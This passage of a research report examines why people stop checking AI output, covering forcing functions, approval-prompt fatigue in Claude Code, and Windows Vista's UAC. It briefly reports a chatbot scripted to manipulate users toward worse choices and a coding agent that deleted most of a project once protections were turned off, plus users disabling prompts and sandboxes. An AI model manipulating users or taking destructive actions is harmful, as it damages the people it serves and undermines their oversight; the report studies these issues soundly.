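(The figures for the AI groups combine the average without AI with Dell'Acqua's estimated effects.)

Every recruiter with an AI used the same interface, so friction can't explain why those with the less accurate AI spent so much longer on each application. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But "falling asleep" seems too strong for the other groups, because recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI. The less accurate AI made recruiters take longer than that, perhaps because they had to weigh its advice against their own view.

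The extra time didn't clearly improve their decisions. The one-point gap in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be noise. Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that accounted for the recruiters' confidence, and the group with the less accurate AI did better by about 0.2 points, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The paper doesn't report what share of the AI's errors recruiters caught.

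Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have done better to accept all its recommendations, because overruling it lowered their accuracy to about 74%. Collins also notes that, besides giving different percentages, the recruiters' instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as performing "well" with "some". Recruiters may have been reacting to the praise. Collins doubts that a repeat of the experiment would show the difference in accuracy, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to reappear.

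The recruiters with the nearly perfect AI made the best decisions by far, so this experiment doesn't support using worse AI, though people sometimes cite it as a case for doing so. Dell'Acqua writes that getting the best from people and AI together may require lower-quality AI, but HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* says the work isn't a recommendation to deploy older, worse models.

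### The reasons people give

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. Participants described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically during about 59% of them. Critical thinking here included setting a goal and refining a prompt, as well as checking an answer.

The more confident people were that the AI could do a task, the less often they reported thinking critically. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds that they reported it. Confidence in their own ability to do the task or to judge the AI's answer was associated with more reported critical thinking. General trust in AI made no detectable difference after adjusting for these task-specific views.

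Lee and colleagues also counted the obstacles people mentioned in their own words. Eighty-three people mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 58 had trouble inspecting its answers (often because they didn't know the subject), 55 considered the task trivial, and 44 mentioned a lack of time. These counts suggest that trust matters more than haste. But people may find it easier to say that the AI is good than that they were in a hurry, and the survey didn't measure whether the AI deserved their trust.

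Members of the public give similar reasons. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. About 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never.

Some who didn't check said they used AI only for unimportant things. Others had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust it. A third group thought checking defeated the purpose. One of them wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Kelley and colleagues didn't report how many people gave each reason, so we can't tell which was most common.

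The 75% figure probably overstates how much people check, because it is self-reported and someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say they check sometimes. When Pew tracked people's Google use, they clicked a source cited in the AI summary on only about 1% of the pages that had one.

However, people who were very familiar with generative AI had 2.6 times the odds of saying it often makes mistakes, compared with people who weren't familiar with it. This suggests that using AI more doesn't simply make people believe it's reliable. Someone can know an AI often makes mistakes and still decide that a particular answer isn't worth checking.

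### When someone else pays for the error

Skipping a check can be sensible for the reviewer but bad for everybody else. In the earlier example of the $2 check, if the reviewer bears only $50 of the $200 loss and the employer or a customer bears the rest, the reviewer gains by checking only when more than 8% of outputs are wrong. Checking is worthwhile overall at any error rate above 2%, so between those two rates a reasonable reviewer skips checks that ought to happen.

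Two people in Lee and colleagues' survey described something like this. A sales representative had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, which left little time to think about what the AI wrote. Someone who used ChatGPT for marketing campaigns left the checking to others on the team. That works only if they know the text is unchecked and have time to read it.

Dell'Acqua's mathematical model contains the same conflict. A recruiter can follow the AI without effort, or make an effort that guarantees the right decision. The recruiter's payoff is the chance of being right, minus C if they make the effort. Effort is therefore worthwhile only when the chance that a candidate is good, given the AI's output, is between C and 1 − C.

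If C is 0.1 and the AI is useless, leaving the chances at 50:50, the recruiter makes the effort, is always right and gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the AI instead makes the recruiter 92% sure, following it gives 0.92, so the recruiter stops making the effort. The recruiter is slightly better off, but the employer goes from no wrong decisions to 8 in every 100. This exaggerates the damage because it assumes that effort always produces the right answer, while real recruiters were right only 72% of the time without AI.

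An employer could pay reviewers for each error they find, but the payment would have to rise as the AI improves. If reviewers catch half of the errors, a reviewer finds one in every 40 outputs at a 5% error rate and needs $80 per error to cover the $2 cost of each check. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer finds one in every 200 outputs and needs $400, which is more than the error would have cost. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a formal analysis by Bastani and Cachon that similarly finds that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate.

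### When people trust an AI too soon

People have to guess an AI's error rate, and a run of good answers is weak evidence that the rate is low. By the rule of thumb in *Counting the Bandages*, someone would have to audit 150 outputs and find no errors before concluding that fewer than 2% are wrong. If their checks catch only half the errors, they would need to audit 300.

Many people seem to decide to trust an AI before they can know how often it is wrong. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built an AI system for reviewing research literature that stops at set points until a researcher approves its work. After a trial that was probably too short to show how often the system was wrong, 22 of 63 participants said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. The survey recorded only what participants said they would do, and didn't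 test whether they would have missed anything.

Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed had even less evidence for their trust in AI. One trusted it because it has access to the whole internet. People who stop checking after the AI does well at first also stop learning how often it errs, so they may not notice if it starts making more mistakes because a later version is worse or their questions have become harder.

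*Counting the Bandages* directly measured how a false belief about the error rate affects checking, but the reviewer was an AI model. It checked financial figures that another model had drafted, using a tool that showed one line of a company's accounts at a time. When 30% of the figures were wrong but the experimenter told the reviewer that 3% were, it looked up about seven fewer lines per draft than it otherwise did. It is not known whether people would react as strongly.

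Long before chatbots, psychologists studied a related problem called automation complacency, in which people who supervise an automated system monitor it too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention.

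That partly fits the cost-benefit account, because watching a machine takes attention away from whatever else needs it. Experiments in which people only review could also make them look more careful than they would be at work. A developer who is writing one feature while an agent builds another is in the situation Parasuraman and Manzey describe.

### Why people miss rare errors even when they look

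The worked example assumed that a check finds half of the errors however common they are. Experiments on visual search suggest that people find a smaller share when errors are rare.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" start to give up each search sooner.

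Fleck and Mitroff (2007, *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*) thought that many of these people had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They had 20 people look for tools among pictures of other objects, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Screens with a tool | Tools missed, no correction allowed | Tools missed, correction allowed |
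|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When people could correct their answers, most of the extra misses disappeared. Approval prompts often don't allow corrections, because a command runs as soon as someone approves it. For example, a person who approves `terraform destroy` and immediately realises the mistake can't take the approval back.

Other remedies have had mixed results. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes, including forcing people to answer more slowly. People found more rare targets only when the researchers mixed in bursts of trials with frequent targets and told people whether they were right, but this also produced more false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards can reduce the problem, as we would expect if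 people look harder for things that matter more to them.

The problem may be worse for very rare errors. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The game's designers may also have made some of the rare items harder to recognise.

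These experiments resemble some kinds of AI review more than others. People in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment typically answered in under three seconds, much as someone might when faced with a stream of approval prompts. Radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and Fleck and Mitroff cite a study in which the rarity of disease had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected it. A careful review of a pull request is probably more like reading an X-ray, though it also depends on understanding the code rather than spotting a shape.

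If errors do become harder to catch as they become rarer, a better AI weakens the case for checking in two ways. It makes fewer errors, and a check is less likely to catch the ones it does make. If the error rate is 1% and a check costs 50 cents, checking stops being worthwhile if the share of errors it catches falls from a half to a quarter. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that verifying very accurate output can therefore become more expensive. The AI would still make fewer errors in total, even though people would catch a smaller share of them.

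### How to separate the two explanations

Much of the evidence that convenience makes people check less could also be explained by the AI being reliable. Users may accept more of Claude Code's prompts than they used to because they have grown careless, or because Claude proposes fewer things worth refusing. The rise in approvals among code reviewers could have either cause too. People also question Claude less when it produces a finished document or program, but Claude may make fewer mistakes in that kind of work.

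The experiments that avoid this problem mostly changed either convenience or accuracy, but not both. Gould and colleagues locked the confirm button for longer or shorter periods but planted errors at the same rate for everyone. Dell'Acqua changed the AI's accuracy but kept the interface the same. Park and colleagues compared good and bad algorithms at different speeds, but the delay came before people saw the algorithm's answer and didn't affect how easily they could accept it.

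A better experiment would vary the error rate, the effort of accepting and the effort of checking independently. Each participant could check 100 AI-written invoice summaries against the original invoices and pay a small fine for each missed error. The experimenters would randomly assign each participant an error rate of 10% or 1%, an accept button that worked at once or after five seconds, and an invoice that appeared beside the summary or in a separate program. The software would record who opened or scrolled through the invoice. The last summary would contain the same error for everyone, so that its difficulty couldn't differ between groups.

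If people check less because the AI is usually right, they should inspect fewer invoices when 1% of the summaries are wrong than when more are, regardless of how the accept button works. If they check less because accepting is easy, the five-second delay should make them inspect more invoices at both error rates. The checking condition also predicts that moving the invoice closer will matter more at the 1% rate, where only an easy check is worth making.

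The researchers could also tell half of the participants the true error rate and let the others work it out. Comparing the two halves would show whether people skip checks because errors are rare or because they misjudge how rare errors are.

With one shared error per person, reliably detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 40% would take about 390 people on each side of a comparison. Because each person counts towards all three comparisons, about 780 people in total would be enough for the main effects, fewer than the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study. Testing whether the effects depend on one another would take more people.

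## Does friction added on purpose help people catch errors?

Adding friction on purpose sometimes helps people catch errors, but the evidence is mixed. In the best-known experiment, people who got bad advice from an AI found the right answer 27% of the time when the software made them stop and think, compared with 8% when it didn't. People with no AI found it 49% of the time. Most later experiments found no clear benefit from slowing people down or making them do more.

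### Steps designed to make people think

A cognitive forcing function is an interface step designed to make people think before they can see or accept an AI suggestion. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors may work through a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis or explicitly rule out an alternative. Researchers have adapted it to AI tools in several ways:

- People give their own answer before they see the AI's, so that the AI's answer can't anchor theirs.
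- The AI's answer stays hidden until people ask for it, since they may pay more attention to advice they requested.
- People wait for the AI's answer, which gives them time to form their own view.
- People answer a question about the AI's work before they can accept it.
- The tool shows only part of the AI's reasoning, and people have to work out the rest.

Making people decide first, ask for the AI's answer or wait for it adds production friction, because these steps come before the answer. A required question adds acceptance friction. Some tools highlight parts of a text, which is also meant to make people look more closely but requires no action.

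All of these designs assume that people could spot more of the AI's errors if they tried. On this view, people form a general impression of how good the AI is and follow its suggestions out of habit instead of weighing each one, even when a suggestion comes with an explanation they could check.

### An AI that misread photos of meals

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea with photos of meals. For each photo, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They chose each from a list of about ten.

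A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised in a photo and suggested replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrate. It was right on 75% of the questions. On the rest, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one. Participants could catch this error by comparing the AI's list with the photo.

The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, each of whom used two of the software's six versions. One version had no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three each added a forcing step, which required people to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image.

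| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing steps clearly reduced overreliance, but they undid less than half of the harm from the bad advice. People still followed wrong suggestions about half the time.

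Across all questions, people did about equally well with and without a forcing step, possibly because forcing also made them reject some good advice. The averages imply that, on questions the AI got right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary advice and about 67% of the time with a forcing step. That difference may be noise. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a small loss on the questions it got right could cancel out a large gain on the questions it got wrong.

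This would matter more with a more accurate AI. If the same gains and losses held for an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would lower people's overall score by about 4 points. Forcing could still be worthwhile where following bad advice does far more harm than ignoring good advice, such as when the AI suggests a command that would delete a database.

The three forcing steps didn't differ detectably, but only about 44 people used each version with AI, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It doesn't show that a 30-second wait works as well as deciding first.

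### Who benefits, and who minds

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. They split participants into a higher and a lower half and concluded that cognitive forcing helped the higher half more.

| When the AI was wrong | Higher half: explanation | Higher half: forcing | Lower half: explanation | Lower half: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
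| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Also chose the best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Followed the AI | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Both halves got better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 points in the higher half and 17 in the lower. The other two improvements were statistically significant only in the higher half, but that doesn't show that the halves differed. Each half had fewer people than the full sample, so a real improvement could easily fall short of significance.

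A larger experiment, cited in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern among 373 people who made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. The type of decision may also have contributed to the failure. People can't tell that a prediction of violence is wrong by looking at it, as they sometimes can when an AI makes a mistake about a photo of a meal.

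Direct comparisons in the meal experiment show little sign of the apparent trade-off it is also known for, in which people disliked the designs that helped them most. On five-point scales, people rated their trust in the AI at 3.91 with ordinary advice and 3.72 with a forcing step, and their wish to use the system often at 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was statistically significant, and people found the task about equally difficult either way. But they rated the software as more complex with a forcing step (2.95 versus 2.64).

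People in the higher half trusted and liked the forcing designs less, by about 0.3 points on each scale, but people in the lower half did not.

The claim of a trade-off rests mainly on correlations. People who did better on the questions the AI got wrong tended to trust the AI less and want to use the system less. But they had probably noticed more of the AI's mistakes, so their lower ratings may have been a reaction to those mistakes rather than to the friction.

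### Questions that people must answer

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested required questions on longer pieces of AI work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

People first rated how ready the plan and draft were to use. One group then had to state the assumptions behind at least one step of the AI's plan. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted errors.

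The group that was asked about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and the group that was asked "what if" missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but no group differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore suggests that asking about assumptions works better than asking "what if", but it doesn't show that either question works better than asking nothing.

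A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. People asked about assumptions had the highest unadjusted accuracy of any group, but in this analysis their odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half the control group's. People were also more accurate on the tasks with planted errors after adjustment, although they had been less accurate on them before it. The researchers may have accidentally coded accurate feedback as inaccurate in this analysis, in which case it would favour the question about assumptions.

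People who answered both kinds of questions rated them as more helpful than people who answered only one kind did, but they didn't catch significantly more errors than anyone else. So people's opinions of a forcing step may be a poor guide to whether it works.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a required written reply as a defence against manipulation. They had 150 people use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The chatbot was scripted to steer them ten times. For example, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than a nearby alternative.

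For some participants, a separate AI model monitored the conversation. When it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and the screen showed the suspected tactic and a question to think about. One group could dismiss this warning, while another had to type a reply before continuing.

| | Steered recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
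| Warning that required a reply | 63.0% |

Only the warnings that people could dismiss had a statistically significant effect. Half of the people who got no warnings chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got warnings they could dismiss. The researchers had expected warnings that required a reply to work best, but they found no sign that requiring a reply added any benefit. With only 30 people per group, the gap between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance, so they couldn't show that requiring a reply did harm either.

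Replying may have become a chore. Based on the model's error rates, each person in that group would have had to answer about 13 warnings, roughly four of them at points where the researchers hadn't planned any manipulation. Replies had no minimum length, so people could type anything to get past a warning. The experiment didn't measure how much thought they put into their replies.

Following a recommendation isn't always a mistake, and nobody had to pay for the hotel, but the result suggests that a warning can help by telling people what to look for, even if it barely slows them down. Questions can help too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged arguments better when an AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave an explanation.

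### Writing an answer before seeing the AI's

Deciding first is simple when the answer is an ingredient on a list. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) tried it with written answers. They asked 34 employees of a large company to answer eight questions about topics such as parental leave and travel rules. For each question, people had a reference document and an AI-drafted reply that they could use, edit or ignore. Half of the drafts were hallucinations, meaning they sounded plausible but the document didn't support them.

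Each person used one of three designs for half of their tasks. Some wrote their own reply before seeing the AI's, some read the document first, and others saw passages highlighted according to how closely they matched the AI's reply.

None of the designs detectably reduced the damage from hallucinations. The researchers scored each reply on six yes-or-no questions about its quality. Replies averaged 5.8 when the AI's draft was sound and 4.3 when it was a hallucination. The experiment had too few participants to rule out a moderate benefit.

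People also had limited room to improve, because they were already rejecting most of the bad drafts. They used the AI's text in 92% of the tasks where it was sound but only 13% of those where it was a hallucination. They had the document in front of them and had been instructed to check the AI's reply against it.

Writing first didn't always protect people from the AI's mistakes. One participant initially wrote that they didn't have the information, then saw the AI's draft and submitted its unsupported claim about retirement benefits. Others submitted both their own answer and the AI's. One reply to a question about personal hotel bookings began with the AI's false statement that employees could use the company credit card, then correctly told them to use their own.

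People who disagree with the AI have to pick one answer when choosing from a list, but when writing a reply they can include both their own answer and the AI's, even if the two contradict each other. This may be one reason deciding first doesn't work as well for written work.

One participant liked that the highlighting let them find the relevant text without reading the whole document, but another said the tool nearly always highlighted the wrong part. Wrong highlights could make checking worse by drawing people away from the text that would expose the error.

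Withholding part of the AI's reasoning hasn't clearly worked better than showing all of it either. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, an experiment by de Jong and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, but that the complete solution worked even better.

### Effects on tasks without added friction

Friction in one place can also change what people do elsewhere. In the second-button experiment by Collins and colleagues, the extra click applied only to topics where people had beaten the AI in a short quiz. Biology questions never required the extra click, but people in the friction group still asked for the AI's answer less often on those questions.

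This side effect is worrying because the AI answered about 90% of the biology questions correctly and the participants only 67%. They had become less willing to use the AI on the topic where it could help them most. Their biology scores didn't fall, but they might have done better if they had asked the AI more often.

The reminder of the scores may have caused more of this change than the extra click. One participant called it "a major factor" in deciding not to look. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who learned that the AI was weak on some topics may have assumed it was weak on others too.

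Ashktorab and colleagues saw hints of the opposite effect. Some tasks had no forcing step. On those, people who had to write their own reply on other tasks used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% for the highlighting group. The difference wasn't statistically significant. If it's real, people may have been making up for the extra effort by relying on the AI when they could.

### When a forcing step is likely to work

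Forcing steps seem most promising when people already have what they need to spot the error. In the meal experiment, people found the right ingredient about half the time without help, so many of those who followed bad advice could probably have done better alone. People in Gould and colleagues' lockout experiment also had what they needed, because the correct number was still on the screen.

A forcing step may get people to make a check, but it can't supply knowledge they lack. In the cost-benefit inequality, it doesn't directly raise d, the chance that the check finds an error. For example, a user who has to wait ten seconds before approving `npm test` still can't see the script that the command will run.

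None of these experiments directly compared experts with novices. Experts might benefit more, because they can form a useful opinion before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues have some confidence that their result would carry over to experts, because experts also rely on mental shortcuts. But experts may also be less likely to change their minds. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people more familiar with generative AI were less likely to change their rating after the questions, though we can't tell whether they were being stubborn or had judged the work well the first time.

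People also need a reason to make the effort. In one small test, 38 software engineering students spent 25 minutes on Python tasks with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Half used a modified version that made them type out its suggestions instead of accepting them with a keystroke. It also highlighted code pasted from the AI and added AI comments on their work.

The two groups didn't differ detectably in mental effort, frustration, the number of tasks they started or whether their code compiled. Many students felt rushed, although they had been told they didn't need to finish. Several ignored the comments or never noticed the highlighting, but they couldn't ignore the typing. Some students found it annoying, and others said it made them think about the code. The test had no planted errors, so it doesn't show whether typing helped anyone catch a mistake.

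A step that people can't ignore may help if it also directs them to the right information. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research on security warnings in which people were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision when the design temporarily blocked a risky action. Those designs interrupted people only when there was a risk, whereas the modified Copilot slowed every suggestion.

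### Whether the friction itself becomes routine

All these effects could fade once people get used to the extra step. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and Ghosh and colleagues' sessions about an hour, while a developer might face the same step thousands of times in a year.

People could easily learn to get through an added step without thinking. If they have to answer before seeing the AI's answer, they can enter any guess, and if they have to identify an assumption, they can pick the first option on the list. The step would then take time without adding any review, and a log of completed answers would make them look careful.

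Ghosh and colleagues found little sign of this in their experiment, where people typically answered questions about several steps of the AI's plan even though only one was required. But they did just five tasks, and they could earn a bonus for good feedback. Evidence from ordinary warnings is less encouraging because people get used to them, though Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite work showing that this happens more slowly when a warning's appearance changes.

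Using forcing steps less often might help too. Both Buçinca et al. and Ashktorab et al. suggest saving them for cases where the AI's confidence is low. People would then have more reason to take them seriously. But this would work only if the AI's confidence tended to be low when it was wrong, because people would get no extra prompt to check its confident errors.

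## What does added friction cost in time, adoption and workarounds?

The most serious drawback of added friction is that people may switch the safeguard off and lose its protection entirely. In mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with approval prompts turned off. Friction can also waste time, discourage people from using a tool and lead them to reject good advice, but there is less evidence of these effects from real use.

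### Time and output

An approval prompt takes seconds to answer, but it can delay work for hours if it stops an agent that nobody is watching. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If it had stopped for approval at 10:15, it might have sat idle until morning.

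Vorwerck also reports that Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. That figure doesn't measure how much time people save, because an agent that runs longer may leave them more to review.

Anthropic says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, and presents this as a benefit of fewer interruptions. It doesn't explain how it made the comparison. These customers chose to turn auto mode on, and those who do probably already give agents the most work. If developers who already merge ten pull requests a week adopt auto mode and developers who merge eight don't, the adopters will ship 25% more even if auto mode has no effect.

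Anthropic could get a better estimate from its own rollout. It changed the default on some plans in August and on others later, so it could check whether output rose more on the plans that changed first. Randomly assigning the default for new users would be better still. Either way, counting pull requests wouldn't show whether the extra ones were any good.

### Less use, and good advice turned down

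People sometimes respond to friction by using a tool less. In the second-button experiment, participants consulted the AI less often, and compar:IA's visitors asked fewer follow-up questions after long waits. Friction can also lead people to stop using a service altogether. In *Update on UAC*, a 2009 post about Windows security prompts, DeVaan mentions switching banks because the old one's online security had become so convoluted.

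Experiments are a poor way to estimate how many people would stop using a tool because of added friction, since participants can't switch to another tool. People in the meal-photo experiment rated the software as more complex when it had a forcing step, but they still had to finish the task.

Friction can also make people reject safe requests. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the fullest prompt cut approvals of unsafe requests from 55.0% to 24.2%, but it also cut approvals of safe ones from 91.7% to 85.8%. That was worthwhile when half of the requests were unsafe. If only 1 request in 100 were unsafe and people behaved the same way, the fullest prompt would lead them to refuse about 31 more unsafe requests and about 584 more safe ones out of every 10,000, or about 19 needless refusals for each additional unsafe request refused.

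As with forcing steps, this could still be worthwhile for actions that could do serious harm, but not for ones that are easy to undo.

### How people get around approval prompts

Anthropic published three figures on how Claude Code users avoided prompts in mid-2026:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week.
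- 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips prompts.

Some of these workarounds are sensible. A developer who runs `npm test` 40 times a day has good reason to let it run without approval, but the 62% figure includes both that developer and someone who turned off every prompt.

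Other rules remove far more protection than they seem to. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any program. It isn't clear whether these percentages cover all active command-line users or only those who wrote rules. If they cover all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had approved almost everything in advance, compared with about half if they cover only rule writers.

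The 25% figure is the clearest sign that people are removing the safeguard. But some of those sessions may have run in a sandbox, where skipping prompts is much less risky, and heavy users are counted many times.

We also can't tell how many people turned prompts off out of annoyance and how many wanted to let the agent work unattended. Both reasons appear in the accounts from Gusto, a payroll software company. Anthropic says permission fatigue was pushing Gusto's engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. One engineer told Vorwerck that auto mode was far faster than permission prompts, and better than turning them off because it still checked whether the agent was doing what he had asked.

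### Damage to people's files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows what can go wrong when nobody reviews an agent's actions. In 80 of its 290 public reports, users had let the agent act without asking, while 31 involved uninformative prompts. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

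People abandon sandboxes as well as prompts. Some tools run commands in a sandbox, then offer to rerun a command outside it when the sandbox blocks something the command needs. In the study, repeated offers of this kind pushed people to disable the sandbox altogether.

We can't estimate from these reports how much riskier it is to turn prompts off. The 80 cases make up 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts, so the share alone doesn't show that auto-approval makes damage more likely. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the reports cover 13 tools and more than two years. Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm, while the rest describe possible attacks or weaknesses. People are also more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a small mistake they caught in time.

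### Windows Vista's prompts

Microsoft had a similar problem with Windows Vista, whose User Account Control (UAC) dimmed the screen and asked for approval before any system-level change, such as installing software. Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims* calls it one of Vista's most hated features. One user complained to Microsoft about being "asked if I want to do what I just told the computer to do".

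Some of the annoyance of User Account Control (UAC) in Windows was deliberate. CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008) quotes David Cross, who helped develop UAC, as saying, "The reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users." Microsoft wanted people to stop using accounts with full control of the computer, and software companies to stop writing programs that needed such control.

The pressure on software companies seems to have worked. In the post *User Account Control*, Fathi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of core Windows development, reports that the number of programs and tasks causing prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%, partly because people install less software once they have had a computer for a while.

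The prompts worked less well as review. People with administrator accounts approved 89% of them in the original Vista and 91% after its first major update. As with Claude Code, a high approval rate could just mean that most requests were harmless. But in a Microsoft lab study, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they had seen a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one.

Even so, 88% of Vista users kept UAC on, according to Microsoft research that Cross cited to CRN. Vista users had less to tolerate than Claude Code users, so this figure doesn't show that they were more tolerant. Two-thirds of Vista sessions had no prompts, and Fathi admits the setting for turning UAC off was hard to find. Claude Code users can face dozens of prompts a day and can write a rule from the prompt itself to allow similar actions in future.

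Windows 7 reduced the number of prompts partly by merging duplicates, so people no longer had to approve the same download twice, according to Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control*. It also replaced Vista's on/off choice with four levels. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* says the new default prompted people when a program tried to change the system, but not when they changed Windows settings themselves.

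Before choosing this default, Microsoft gave it to half of a test group and gave the other half Vista-style prompts. DeVaan reports that people became irritated when they saw more than two prompts in a session, which happened in about 1 session in 7 with the Vista-style setting and 1 in 24 with the quieter one. The two groups had similar rates of malware, which suggests that the extra prompts added little protection. But DeVaan doesn't give the number of people or infections, and a small test could easily miss a difference in something as rare as malware.

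Many readers of DeVaan's post objected that under the new default, a program could turn UAC off without the user noticing. They were mostly happy with fewer prompts, but wanted one for any change to UAC itself. DeVaan had replied to earlier versions of this complaint that any malware would already have to be running on the computer to do this. The readers' point still seems reasonable, because this prompt would appear so rarely that it would hardly annoy anyone.

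### When a stricter check protects less

A safeguard's overall catch rate depends on how many errors it catches when it is on and how often people leave it on. The illustrative numbers below assume that each group of users receives 1,000 faulty commands, spread evenly among its members.

| | Quick check | Demanding check |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate when switched on | 40% | 60% |
| Users who switch it off | 5% | 40% |
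| Faulty commands caught | 380 of 1,000 | 360 of 1,000 |

The demanding check is much better than the quick check at catching errors each time someone uses it, but it catches fewer in total. It would catch more in total only if fewer than about 37% of users switched it off.

The result also depends on who switches off the demanding check. If the 40% who do receive 60% of the faulty commands because they use agents the most, the check catches only 240 faulty commands. If they switch it off only for work where mistakes are harmless, it may still prevent more damage than the quick check.

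Switching off approval prompts matters less if users rarely refuse dangerous commands anyway. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of them. If real users did the same and a quarter of sessions had no prompts, about 10% of dangerous commands would be stopped overall. Most of the rest would get through because people approved them, and getting everyone to turn prompts back on would only raise the share stopped to 13.6%.

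### When people accept friction

Some added steps may burden users very little. For *Interaction Friction in AI*, a master's thesis at HEC Montréal, Malaguti (2024) had 34 people do office tasks such as ordering a laptop and claiming expenses. They did some tasks by hand and others with one of three chatbots. One was plain, one also showed a summary of the request, and one also showed the form that the person had to complete.

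In the thesis, tasks took an average of 159 seconds with the plain chatbot, 131 with the summary and 148 with the form, but these differences weren't statistically significant. Neither version with friction did significantly better than the plain chatbot on trust, confidence or perceived usefulness. These results don't support the abstract's claim that controlled friction improved people's experience and performance.

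The thesis found no clear benefit or drawback from friction, but with only about 11 people using each chatbot, it could have missed either. It measured performance only by speed, so we don't know whether friction reduced mistakes. The summary may not count as friction, since it could have made requests easier to check.

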